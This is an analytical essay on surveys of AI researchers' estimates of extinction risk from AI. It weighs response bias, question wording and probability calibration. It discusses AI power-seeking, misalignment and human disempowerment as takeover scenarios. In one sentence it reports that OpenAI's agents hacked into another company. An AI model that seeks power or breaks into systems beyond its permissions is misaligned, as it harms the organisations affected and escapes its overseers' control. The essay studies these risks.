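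The outcome question allows a rough comparison with Müller and Bostrom if we use means for both surveys. The 29 most-cited authors in their survey gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 8 percent, and a decade later 2,704 ESPAI respondents gave it 9 percent. The early group was very small and the surveys define machine intelligence differently, but there is no sign on this question that researchers' average estimate rose much during a decade in which deep learning took over the field and ChatGPT appeared.

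### From zero to 100 percent

Answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. So at least one respondent in twenty, or about 66 people, answered zero or a number that rounds to zero, and at least as many answered 70 percent or more.

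The highest 5% of answers account for at least 3.5 percentage points of the 16.2% mean, so a newspaper report that the average researcher sees a one-in-six chance of catastrophe gives a poor idea of the typical respondent's answer.

A zero could mean that the respondent believes extinction by AI is impossible, or that she considers it so unlikely that she rounded down. David Thorstad, who puts the probability at 0.00002 percent, might well have entered 0 in a survey. This ambiguity has almost no effect on the mean or the median, but it matters when counting how many researchers reject the argument outright.

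On the outcome question, 64 percent of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both the best and the worst of the five outcomes, so the spread does not come from two opposed camps. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least 5 percent. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least 5 percent. Many respondents seem to believe that advanced AI could go very well or very badly.

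According to AI Impacts, respondents who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others, and women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction.

Asking a chatbot the general question gives a misleading impression of agreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked the models for their own estimates, and nine out of ten estimates fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18 percent of their explanations, so they may partly be repeating ESPAI's published results without showing how much the respondents disagreed.

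### Probabilities for parts of the argument

ESPAI also includes questions about claims in the arguments for existential risk. The answers help show what respondents might have been thinking when they gave an overall probability.

Some of these questions concern I. J. Good's idea of runaway self-improvement. Respondents read a short version of the argument, in which AI systems take over nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put the chance that this argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent. Respondents were more doubtful that AI would improve rapidly after reaching high-level machine intelligence. In both 2022 and 2023, they gave a median probability of 10 percent that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after that point, and 60 percent thirty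 years after. These answers barely changed between the two surveys, although respondents' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Many of them apparently came to expect powerful AI sooner without expecting faster change afterward.

In 2023, around 650 respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Large majorities thought it likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals (82 percent) and that some would often surprise people (69 percent). Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance.

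Respondents were more sceptical of power-seeking than of any other trait on the list, even though a single power-seeking system among many would have been enough for a yes. The standard argument for existential risk depends most on this trait. The answers don't show whether respondents had considered instrumental convergence and rejected it or had never come across it.

A respondent can doubt this one step and still give an overall probability near the medians. Someone who assigns 30 percent to power-seeking and 65 percent to each of the argument's other four steps gets 0.3 × 0.65⁴, or about 5 percent. Few respondents probably did this calculation, and some may have been thinking of misuse or gradual disempowerment, which don't require an AI system to seek power.

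### Questions about lesser catastrophes

Other polls are often quoted alongside ESPAI, although their organisers asked about something milder or vaguer than extinction. The best of them is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael and colleagues published in 2022 as *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* It covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The 327 respondents had each recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues and made up about 5 percent of those who qualified. Thirty-six percent of them agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

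The 36 percent figure is striking for a survey taken some months before ChatGPT came out, but it can't be converted into a probability, because one researcher may call an event plausible at 1 percent and another only at 30 percent. Nuclear war would also leave many survivors, so an equally bad AI catastrophe might not be existential. But some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme wording, so the 36 percent may leave out people who were seriously worried about smaller disasters.

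In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. With practical countermeasures, the number of such risks fell to five. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a very expensive wave of cyberattacks could qualify even if nobody died. The results therefore do not show, even when combined with ESPAI's, that experts expect a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030.

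Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Thirty percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent not at all plausible. Forty-nine percent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, 19 percent somewhat negative, and 10 percent extremely negative.

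The last figure is the share of people who chose "extremely negative" as their single best description of the future. It looks similar to the ESPAI medians but isn't comparable, because an ESPAI respondent who gave extinction a 10 percent chance might still expect things to go well. "Major risk" could also include many outcomes short of extinction. The sample was also very small. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random from all AI researchers, a result near 50 percent could easily be off by 10 points.

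Timing may also have affected the answers. Portfolio wrote on 4 October that hardly a day had passed in recent weeks without a warning from an industry expert, so Cybernews surveyed its respondents when alarming news was unusually frequent. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled only 50 Nordic experts that autumn, which gives a margin of error of about 14 points, not counting any bias in how the newspaper chose them.

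### People who work on the risk

Safety researchers give much higher numbers. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about misalignment, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He published the answers in a forum post, *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The median probability was 20 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by too little technical safety research, and 30 percent for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

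Bensinger defined the bad outcome broadly, as a future with drastically less value than it could have had. Someone who expected humanity to survive in comfort could still give this outcome a high probability if she thought the future would miss most of what was possible. A commenter on the post considered whether this definition leads to high estimates, since people are unlikely to arrange the future in a near-perfect way. The commenter also noted that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had produced notably lower estimates. Anonymity alone therefore can't explain the safety researchers' high estimates.

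A more recent poll used a definition closer to ESPAI's. In February 2026, before that year's Summit on Existential Security, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. Their median date for a 50 percent chance of AGI was 2033. The attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, a field that few people enter if they think the danger is negligible. Their answers are good evidence of what the best-informed advocates believe, but citing them as evidence that experts in general have been persuaded would be circular.

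These advocates' estimates overlap with those of many other AI researchers. In December 2024, 26 percent of the people who answered ESPAI's extinction questions, or nearly 390 researchers, gave a probability at least as high as the safety leaders' median.

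## Whether the survey probabilities mean what they seem to mean

Those 390 researchers were about a quarter of the people who answered ESPAI's extinction questions in December 2024. Nine out of ten of the people AI Impacts contacted never replied, and critics have asked what they think. Critics have also objected to the wording of the questions, to reading the percentages literally, and to asking engineers to forecast the fate of humanity at all.

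### Who answers

Suppose we want to know what share of all the invited researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. Call that share p. If r is the response rate, q is the share of respondents who gave such an answer, and s is the share of non-respondents who would have given one, then

p = r·q + (1 − r)·s

About a tenth of the people contacted in December 2024 replied, according to SmartMania, and 51 percent of those respondents answered 10 percent or more. If non-respondents think like respondents, the share of everyone contacted who would give that answer is also 51 percent. If only a quarter of non-respondents would, the share is 0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.25, or about 28 percent. Because respondents make up only a tenth of the people contacted, the estimate depends mostly on what we assume about non-respondents. Without any assumption about them, the share could be anywhere from 5 to 95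 percent.

These assumptions are easier to judge as response rates. The table lists several values of s and the response rates each one implies for the two kinds of researcher.

| Non-respondents at 10% or more (s) | All invited researchers at 10% or more (p) | Response rate of those at 10% or more | Response rate of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 41% | 12% | 8% |
| 25% | 28% | 18% | 7% |
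| 10% | 14% | 36% | 6% |

For p to be 28 percent, the more worried researchers must have been nearly three times as likely to reply as the others. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 round, one critic argued that bias was likely on such a loaded subject, since leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 percent and this survey's was 15. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, replied that a threefold difference would cut a 40 percent share to about 20 percent, but that even a twofold one would surprise him. The largest differences in response rate that AI Impacts had found between groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5 to 1, so he thought the true figure behind a reported 40 percent might be 30 or 50. The same factor applied to the 2024 result gives a range of 41 to 61 percent. However,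 those groups differ in job and seniority, and nobody has measured how response rates differ by opinion about risk.

AI Impacts defends its response rate as normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26 percent and implied a rate of about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey with a typical response rate can still be biased, so AI Impacts' other arguments matter more.

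Opinions about risk can affect who responds only if people know the survey deals with risk. The 2023 invitation did not mention risk, and of the three pages people could view before having to answer anything, only the third mentioned human extinction. Grace and colleagues report that 492 people opened the survey and left without answering, compared with 2,778 who answered. If all 492 had left because they thought the subject was silly, and all would have put the risk below 10 percent, adding them would lower the share of people who put it at 10 percent or more on the general question from 47 to 40 percent.

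About 95 percent of people who answered any question in the 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts calculates that even if the 5 percent who dropped out were the least worried respondents, and the least worried of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5 percent. This addresses concerns about people who gave up halfway, but it is weaker evidence about those who never started, since anyone who had begun could expect $50 for finishing. Completion was much lower, at 73 percent, in the 2022 survey, which Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin quoted in their talk.

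The most persuasive evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ran from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"). In 2023, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment among people who chose "very little" or "a little" was 5 percent, the same as among all respondents. These people are unlikely to have filled in the survey to spread alarm about AI. Only 10.3 percent of respondents chose "a great deal". Even if all of them had put the risk at 10 percent or more, removing them would lower the share at that level on the general question only from 47 to 41 percent.

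Safety enthusiasts did not create the 5 percent median. But if the median is the same among people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject, it must largely reflect first impressions. Christiano thought this complicated the survey's interpretation much more than non-response did.

There is little direct evidence about people who don't respond to these surveys. For the 2012–2013 survey reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 randomly chosen non-respondents, urging them to respond. Three replied, and their forecast dates gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level machines later than others did. A conference speaker refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link to explain why, and 12 used it. Two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences of such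 research, such as advocacy for slowing AI progress.

Other people decline for reasons unrelated to their views on extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that this habit leaves surveys with too many junior people. It probably does, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee and gave higher probabilities, so their low response rate should have lowered the result slightly. Mitchell also criticized the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Correcting for non-response can't fix that, because researchers who publish there were never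 part of the group that p describes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on people who knew the subject in advance and chose to attend a Harvard event about it. Before the event, they gave extinction or disempowerment a mean probability of 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' 16.2 percent. Self-selection may explain only part of the gap, because the two groups also differed in background, and the Harvard survey came more than two years later and used different answer options.

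The obvious way to measure nonresponse bias is to pay a small random sample enough that nearly everyone replies, then compare their answers with those of the other respondents. Grace reported that offering $100 in 2022 had, if anything, lowered the response rate. She still lists much larger payments as an option in her later account of the survey's weaknesses.

### What the questions take for granted

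Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to answer the survey. He told Scientific American that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist one day, which not every researcher expects. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

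He is right that the answer to the outcome question is a conditional probability. Someone who sees a 40 percent chance that such machines will exist, and a 5 percent chance that they would then turn out extremely badly, believes the risk is 2 percent but enters 5. But the other three questions don't assume that the machines will exist, and their means in 2023 were all well above the outcome question's, so the assumption isn't what pushed the headline figures up.

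Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that it was unclear what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist. His criticism is fair, because a respondent who pictures an engineered virus and one who pictures people slowly losing influence over their governments may both enter 10 percent. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in other disasters. A headline saying that researchers see a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates the survey's findings.

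A more specific survey would not necessarily produce lower numbers. The control question names a cause, and it received the highest answers. The blogger Zvi suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that this may be the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than the broader event that includes it. If so, adding the mechanisms van Erven found missing could raise the answers, even though each added detail makes the event less likely.

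Grace replied to these critics that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that there should be at least one survey to find out. She did not claim that it should crowd out research on other harms.

Some critics also distrusted the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has put much of its effort into AI risk. Grace pointed out that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction. She later added that much of the money went to paying respondents, which someone who wanted a biased sample would be unlikely to do. This is a good reply to the suspicion that AI Impacts manipulated who took part. It is a weaker reply to concerns about the choice of topics, since a group with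 no interest in extinction would probably not have asked about it in four ways.

### Whether 5 percent means 5 percent

Few people have much practice with small probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is almost impossible may still write 5 percent because it looks like a small number. In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute report, Ezra Karger and colleagues found evidence of this by asking college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in different ways. Some respondents first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A millionfold drop would turn 5 percent into 1 in 20 million.

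If AI researchers reacted in the same way, the survey results would mean almost nothing, because a typical answer could stand for a risk too small to worry about. That makes this potentially the most serious objection to the surveys. But the test involved members of the public, and Grace and colleagues think that researchers' quantitative training may make them less susceptible. As AI Impacts describes it, the test also added the examples and changed the answer format at the same time, so either could have caused the lower answers. The lightning example may even have misled people, because someone who has just read "1 in 300,000" may choose a similarly small number without having thought any harder about AI.

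AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers meant a tiny probability. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001 percent and feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1. Many respondents also answered 10, 25 or 50 percent, and it would be odd if all of them were trying to express a tiny chance. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably encountered other low-probability risks, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

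The last of these is rather weak, since people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. The first leaves out a simpler way of arriving at 5 percent. Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's post, guessed that many respondents used 5 percent to mean "small chance, don't know". Such respondents are turning a vague feeling into a percentage rather than rounding a calculated number, and people tend to pick 5 when they feel the chance is small. The large number of answers at 25 percent or more is harder to explain away, because no one uses 25 percent to mean "practically never".

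Answers also cluster on round numbers, which makes the median less precise. The 2023 median was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question, and Zvi thought the "real" figure was nearer 8.

Reports can also misstate what respondents' percentages mean. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts predicted, on average, that 23 percent of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched events. The report accompanying *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's introduction to the panel, presented this figure as the probability of the scenario. But the experts were forecasting how the panel would vote, and an expert could predict 23 percent while giving the scenario itself a much lower or higher chance. The institute corrected the wording after readers noticed the error.

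### How well AI researchers forecast

Some answers to ESPAI's questions about automation should agree with one another, so comparing them is a way to check the respondents' forecasting. The answers often disagree. In the 2024 results, there was a gap of more than half a century between the date when machines can do every task and the date when they can do every job. The gap was over sixty years in each of the three earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues suggest that differences between the questions may explain it. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the question about jobs had them consider particular occupations first, such as surgeon and truck driver.

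A cleaner test used a single definition. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within a given number of years. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but asking for years put the 50 percent point 17 years away, and asking for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts also excluded answers from 206 of 2,752 respondents because their probabilities fell as the number of years increased, which is inconsistent because anything feasible within ten years is also feasible within twenty.

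Averaging many answers can cancel individual mistakes, as Grace and colleagues mention in the survey's favour, but only if some answers are too high and others too low. A change of format that doubles the combined forecast has shifted answers across the group in the same direction, and adding respondents would not correct that.

These forecasters also have little track record to check. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, conclude that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to calibrate its methods. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* reports that a 2012 study found experts' long-term predictions about AI no more accurate than those of non-experts. Few long-term predictions made with modern AI in mind had reached their target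 dates by 2012, so the study is weak evidence about today's researchers.

Forecasters could build a better track record on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey, opened on 20 April 2026, that asked how long a software task the best AI model would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, so expertise hardly changed the answer on this question. Forecasts of extinction can never build a usable track record, and a good score on short-term questions would be only indirect evidence of skill at making them.

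In September 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to the International Business Times. He also said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

### A poll about dates

Reassuring surveys deserve the same scrutiny. In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked AAAI fellows only when they thought superintelligence would arrive, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". He described that as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and his article was subtitled with the claim that few of the people who should really know believe AI is a threat to humanity.

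Etzioni had not asked the fellows about a threat. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Stuart Russell had a very good counterexample in Russell himself, one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years" and also one of the best-known researchers warning about the danger. Nick Bostrom, whose book Etzioni was attacking, himself thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 percent of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

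ESPAI's later results confirm that it is a separate question how dangerous high-level machine intelligence will be from when it will arrive. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents came to expect it much sooner, but their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

Dafoe and Russell's own use of survey data was less careful. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey of highly cited researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect of human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Only "extremely bad" meant existential catastrophe, and the same 29 people gave it an average probability of 8 percent. In a published response, Etzioni correctly maintained that his article offered unique data, but those data were about timing.

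### What the numbers can still support

AI Impacts says it ran its survey partly because people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Non-response alone could not reconcile the results with that assumption. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the quartiles of the answers in December 2024 were 1, 10 and 25 percent, so about three quarters of respondents said at least 1 percent. If there were a consensus that the risk is negligible, with nine out of ten invited researchers putting it below 1 percent, a 10 percent overall response rate would mean that 75 percent of the dissenters answered the survey, compared with less than 3 percent of everyone else. A gap that large is very hard to believe when the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress.

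The answer format could still undermine this conclusion. If asking for percentages inflates estimates a million-fold, researchers would agree after all that the danger is tiny. But 36 percent of language researchers called an AI catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible when asked only to agree or disagree. Even though such a catastrophe is less severe than extinction, that much agreement would be surprising if the field privately put the risk of extinction at one in millions. A future round of ESPAI could settle the matter by giving a random half of its respondents the "1 in X" version of the question.

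The survey is much weaker as a measurement of the risk. Hanania concludes from the spread of answers that the field "can't agree on anything", and he is right about the size of the risk. The middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25, many respondents had barely considered the question, and the same people's forecasts of easier things can double when the question format changes. The answers therefore can't establish whether the true risk is closer to 1 percent or 25 percent. Whether they should still influence policy is a separate question.

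## What researchers worry about when they choose the worry themselves

A question about the probability of extinction already mentions extinction, so it can't show whether researchers would raise the subject unprompted. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers about AI in general and let them write their own answers. About 3 percent of the answers named existential risk. People who think the danger is overblown now cite this figure as often as people who fear it cite ESPAI's medians, but the 3 percent is the share of answers that mentioned existential risk unprompted, while the medians are estimates of its probability.

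### An empty box and 51 categories

O'Donovan and colleagues gathered the names of 165,226 authors from AI preprints posted between January 2020 and February 2024. They emailed 99,516 of them, picked at random, and offered no payment. The final dataset has 4,260 respondents. Most of the questions came with a list of answers, but "What one thing most worries you about AI?" had only an empty box, and 3,718 respondents wrote something in it.

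Software for sorting text by topic proved unhelpful, so the team sorted the answers by hand. One researcher drafted categories from a tenth of the answers, the others helped revise the draft, and the team assigned every answer to between one and three of 51 categories. The question asked for one thing, but an answer could count in more than one category, so the published shares add up to about 137 percent.

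The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). The public's poor understanding of AI, general effects on society, hype and bias came next. Existential risk was sixteenth, at 3.4 percent, or roughly 126 people. It also ranked below privacy, unreliable performance, regulation, the concentration of power, inequality and the opacity of AI models.

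The answers were spread across so many categories that no worry got a large share. Only one in ten respondents mentioned even the most common worry. The average category got 2.7 percent, and existential risk got slightly more.

The percentages also depend on where the boundaries between categories were drawn. Karanam, the survey's main coder, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped these boundaries. The published example of "misuse" is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which could also have been coded as malicious use. Several categories similarly border on existential risk: "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0), "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0). The example for "disempowerment" is a worry that humans will eventually lose power as AI systems become more capable. If the loss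 is bad enough, it falls under ESPAI's question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Adding all four categories to existential risk gives 12 percent, if nobody is counted twice.

Twelve percent is a generous total, since the example for "advanced AI" is someone who merely finds AGI the most interesting topic. But the total may also leave out some people who wrote about malicious use and had an engineered pandemic in mind. Karanam notes that few of the respondents who worried about misuse described a specific case, so we can't tell how many did.

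O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. This goes further than their data, because 51 percent of respondents in the same survey agreed that AGI is inevitable and only 24 percent disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so some respondents may have pictured something modest. Still, most of those who expected AGI worried more about something else. About 5 percent of them named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not think AGI inevitable.

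### A low response rate and a rival's complaints

AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, has criticized the methods of the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. In its FAQ, AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for ESPAI's 2023 round. It also says that the researchers did not make their choice of survey population transparent, reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

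The two teams count responses differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started the survey. About 5 percent of those invited finished it, and AI Impacts cites a rate of 4 percent, which includes only the people in the final dataset. All three rates are low, even compared with the 10 percent that ESPAI got in December 2024.

The exclusions are harder to judge. O'Donovan and colleagues say they kept completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent box. If those were the only criteria, 1,058 people must have finished the survey without ticking it, which seems like a lot. AI Impacts dropped 23 percent of its own responses in 2024, so it can't easily object to the number alone, but it gave a clear reason.

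None of this is likely to have hidden a large group whose chief worry is extinction. If 10 percent of everyone invited had that worry, they would have had to respond at about a third the rate of everyone else to produce a result near 3 percent. When critics raised the same problem about ESPAI, Paul Christiano thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, and the same standard should apply here. The survey also mainly reached people in the field, with 75 percent of respondents saying their jobs mostly involved AI. A bigger limitation is that the survey closed in July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents hacked into another company, so the result might not hold today.

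### When researchers rate a list of dangers

ESPAI also includes a question about worries, but respondents rate a supplied list of scenarios by how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, at least a third of respondents thought each of the eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern. Portfolio reports the shares for December 2024, only five months after O'Donovan and colleagues closed their survey. The table sets some of these shares beside the nearest categories from the open question.

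| Worry | Named in answer to the open question | Substantial or extreme concern in ESPAI |
|---|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes | 8.8% | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 1.9% | 77% |
| Growing inequality | 3.8% | about 70% |
| Powerful AI with badly set goals | 4.0% ("alignment and control") | 46% |
| AI that causes a catastrophe | 3.4% ("existential risk") | 43% |

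The pairs don't match exactly, but they are close enough to show that an open question is a poor measure of how many people take a danger seriously. Fewer researchers volunteered manipulation than existential risk, yet 77 percent of ESPAI respondents thought manipulation deserved substantial or extreme concern when asked about it. The 3 percent figure for existential risk therefore doesn't prove that researchers dismiss it, since the same reasoning would imply that they dismiss manipulation even more firmly.

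The ESPAI ratings support O'Donovan and colleagues on the order of concerns. False information ranks well above misaligned AI in both surveys. In ESPAI, inequality, authoritarian control of populations, and dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses also rank well above it. More than half of ESPAI respondents thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved less than substantial concern. ESPAI has many questions about extinction, so this result is hard to blame on organisers wanting to play the subject down.

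A rating scale has its own weakness, because a respondent can tick "substantial" for every item without choosing between them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts from many fields, includes both a rating and a choice. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. In late 2025 the experts rated the severity of 24 risks, each rating only those within their expertise. Then every expert picked the three risks from the full list that most concerned them for the period up to 2030.

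The experts chose AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8 percent), followed by the centralization of power (23.5), disinformation (22.1), the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6) and AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.6). Misalignment was not among these five, although the experts who rated it gave it about a 17 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new measures. Overreliance on AI showed the opposite pattern, ranking eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth in severity. Different people answered the two questions, so *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that some experts may have picked the risks that stood out most to them outside their own field.

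The 17 percent is not an estimate of existential risk. The study's definition of catastrophe covered more than a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than a permanent global dictatorship, which would count as existential under most definitions. The five-year limit also excludes many worries about misaligned AI. An expert who expected humans to lose control in 2045 would have had no reason to pick it.

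### More safety research, at no agreed speed

Researchers agree much more about safety research than about which danger is worst. In ESPAI's 2016 round, 47 percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, put the share at 68 percent, and ESPAI found 70 percent in 2023 and 72 percent in 2024. The share who wanted it prioritized "much more" reached a third in 2022, over twice the 2016 figure.

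Safety's share of papers at the largest machine-learning conferences roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, but the share of researchers who wanted safety research to have higher priority stayed at about 70 percent. Because the question was about priority relative to the present, we might have expected support to fall as the field grew.

This is good evidence that safety research is popular, but not that its supporters are worried about extinction. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* described safety to respondents as work that makes AI systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher who only wants chatbots to stop inventing court cases could support that work. Respondents also didn't have to say which other research should lose funding.

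ESPAI's respondents were divided over the pace of AI development. Portfolio reports that in 2024, when asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5 to 9 percent.

If 51 percent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more and only 34 percent preferred a slower pace, then at least one respondent in six saw a serious risk but did not prefer to slow down. They may think that AI will cure diseases soon enough to justify the risk, or that a slowdown would let someone less careful take the lead. Some may not have connected the two questions.

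Opinion on pace may have changed since. Playtech reports that nearly four in ten of the 103 researchers whom Cybernews polled in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle, apparently writing about the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. But the question was about the most advanced systems, not the global pace of AI development. Most of the 103 also saw the major risks in how people would use AI and how its spread would affect society, much like the researchers who filled in the empty box two years earlier.

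Experts can support caution and still be optimistic about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts. Fifty-six percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of American adults, according to Portfolio. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues note that the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. They also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, in which the largest group, 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent could easily be among them, since she thinks there is a 90 percent chance it won't happen.

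### How one person can give both answers

Hanna, the hypothetical researcher who studies tumours in medical scans, typed 10 when ESPAI asked about human extinction. If O'Donovan and colleagues then asked her what one thing worries her most about AI, she might say extinction, or she might say that hospitals will buy software that misses tumours in patients unlike those it was trained on.

A researcher who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction might still write about faulty software when she chooses the worry herself. She might score each worry from 0 to 1 on how likely it is, how near it is and how much she could do about it, then multiply the scores. Extinction gets 0.1 for likelihood, 0.2 for nearness because she imagines it decades away, and 0.05 for her ability to help because she has no idea where she would start. The product is 0.001. Faulty software gets 0.95 for likelihood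 because she has already seen it happen, 1 for nearness, and 0.5 for her ability to help because testing such software is her job. The product is 0.475, which is 475 times as large.

The calculation leaves out how bad each outcome would be. If Hanna thought human extinction was more than 475 times as bad as the missed tumours, extinction would have the larger expected loss. Most people would probably put the ratio far higher. So the two answers are compatible only if what worries someone most can differ from what they think has the largest expected loss, and for most people it surely can. A parent can worry more about a child's exams than about nuclear war without believing that exams matter more.

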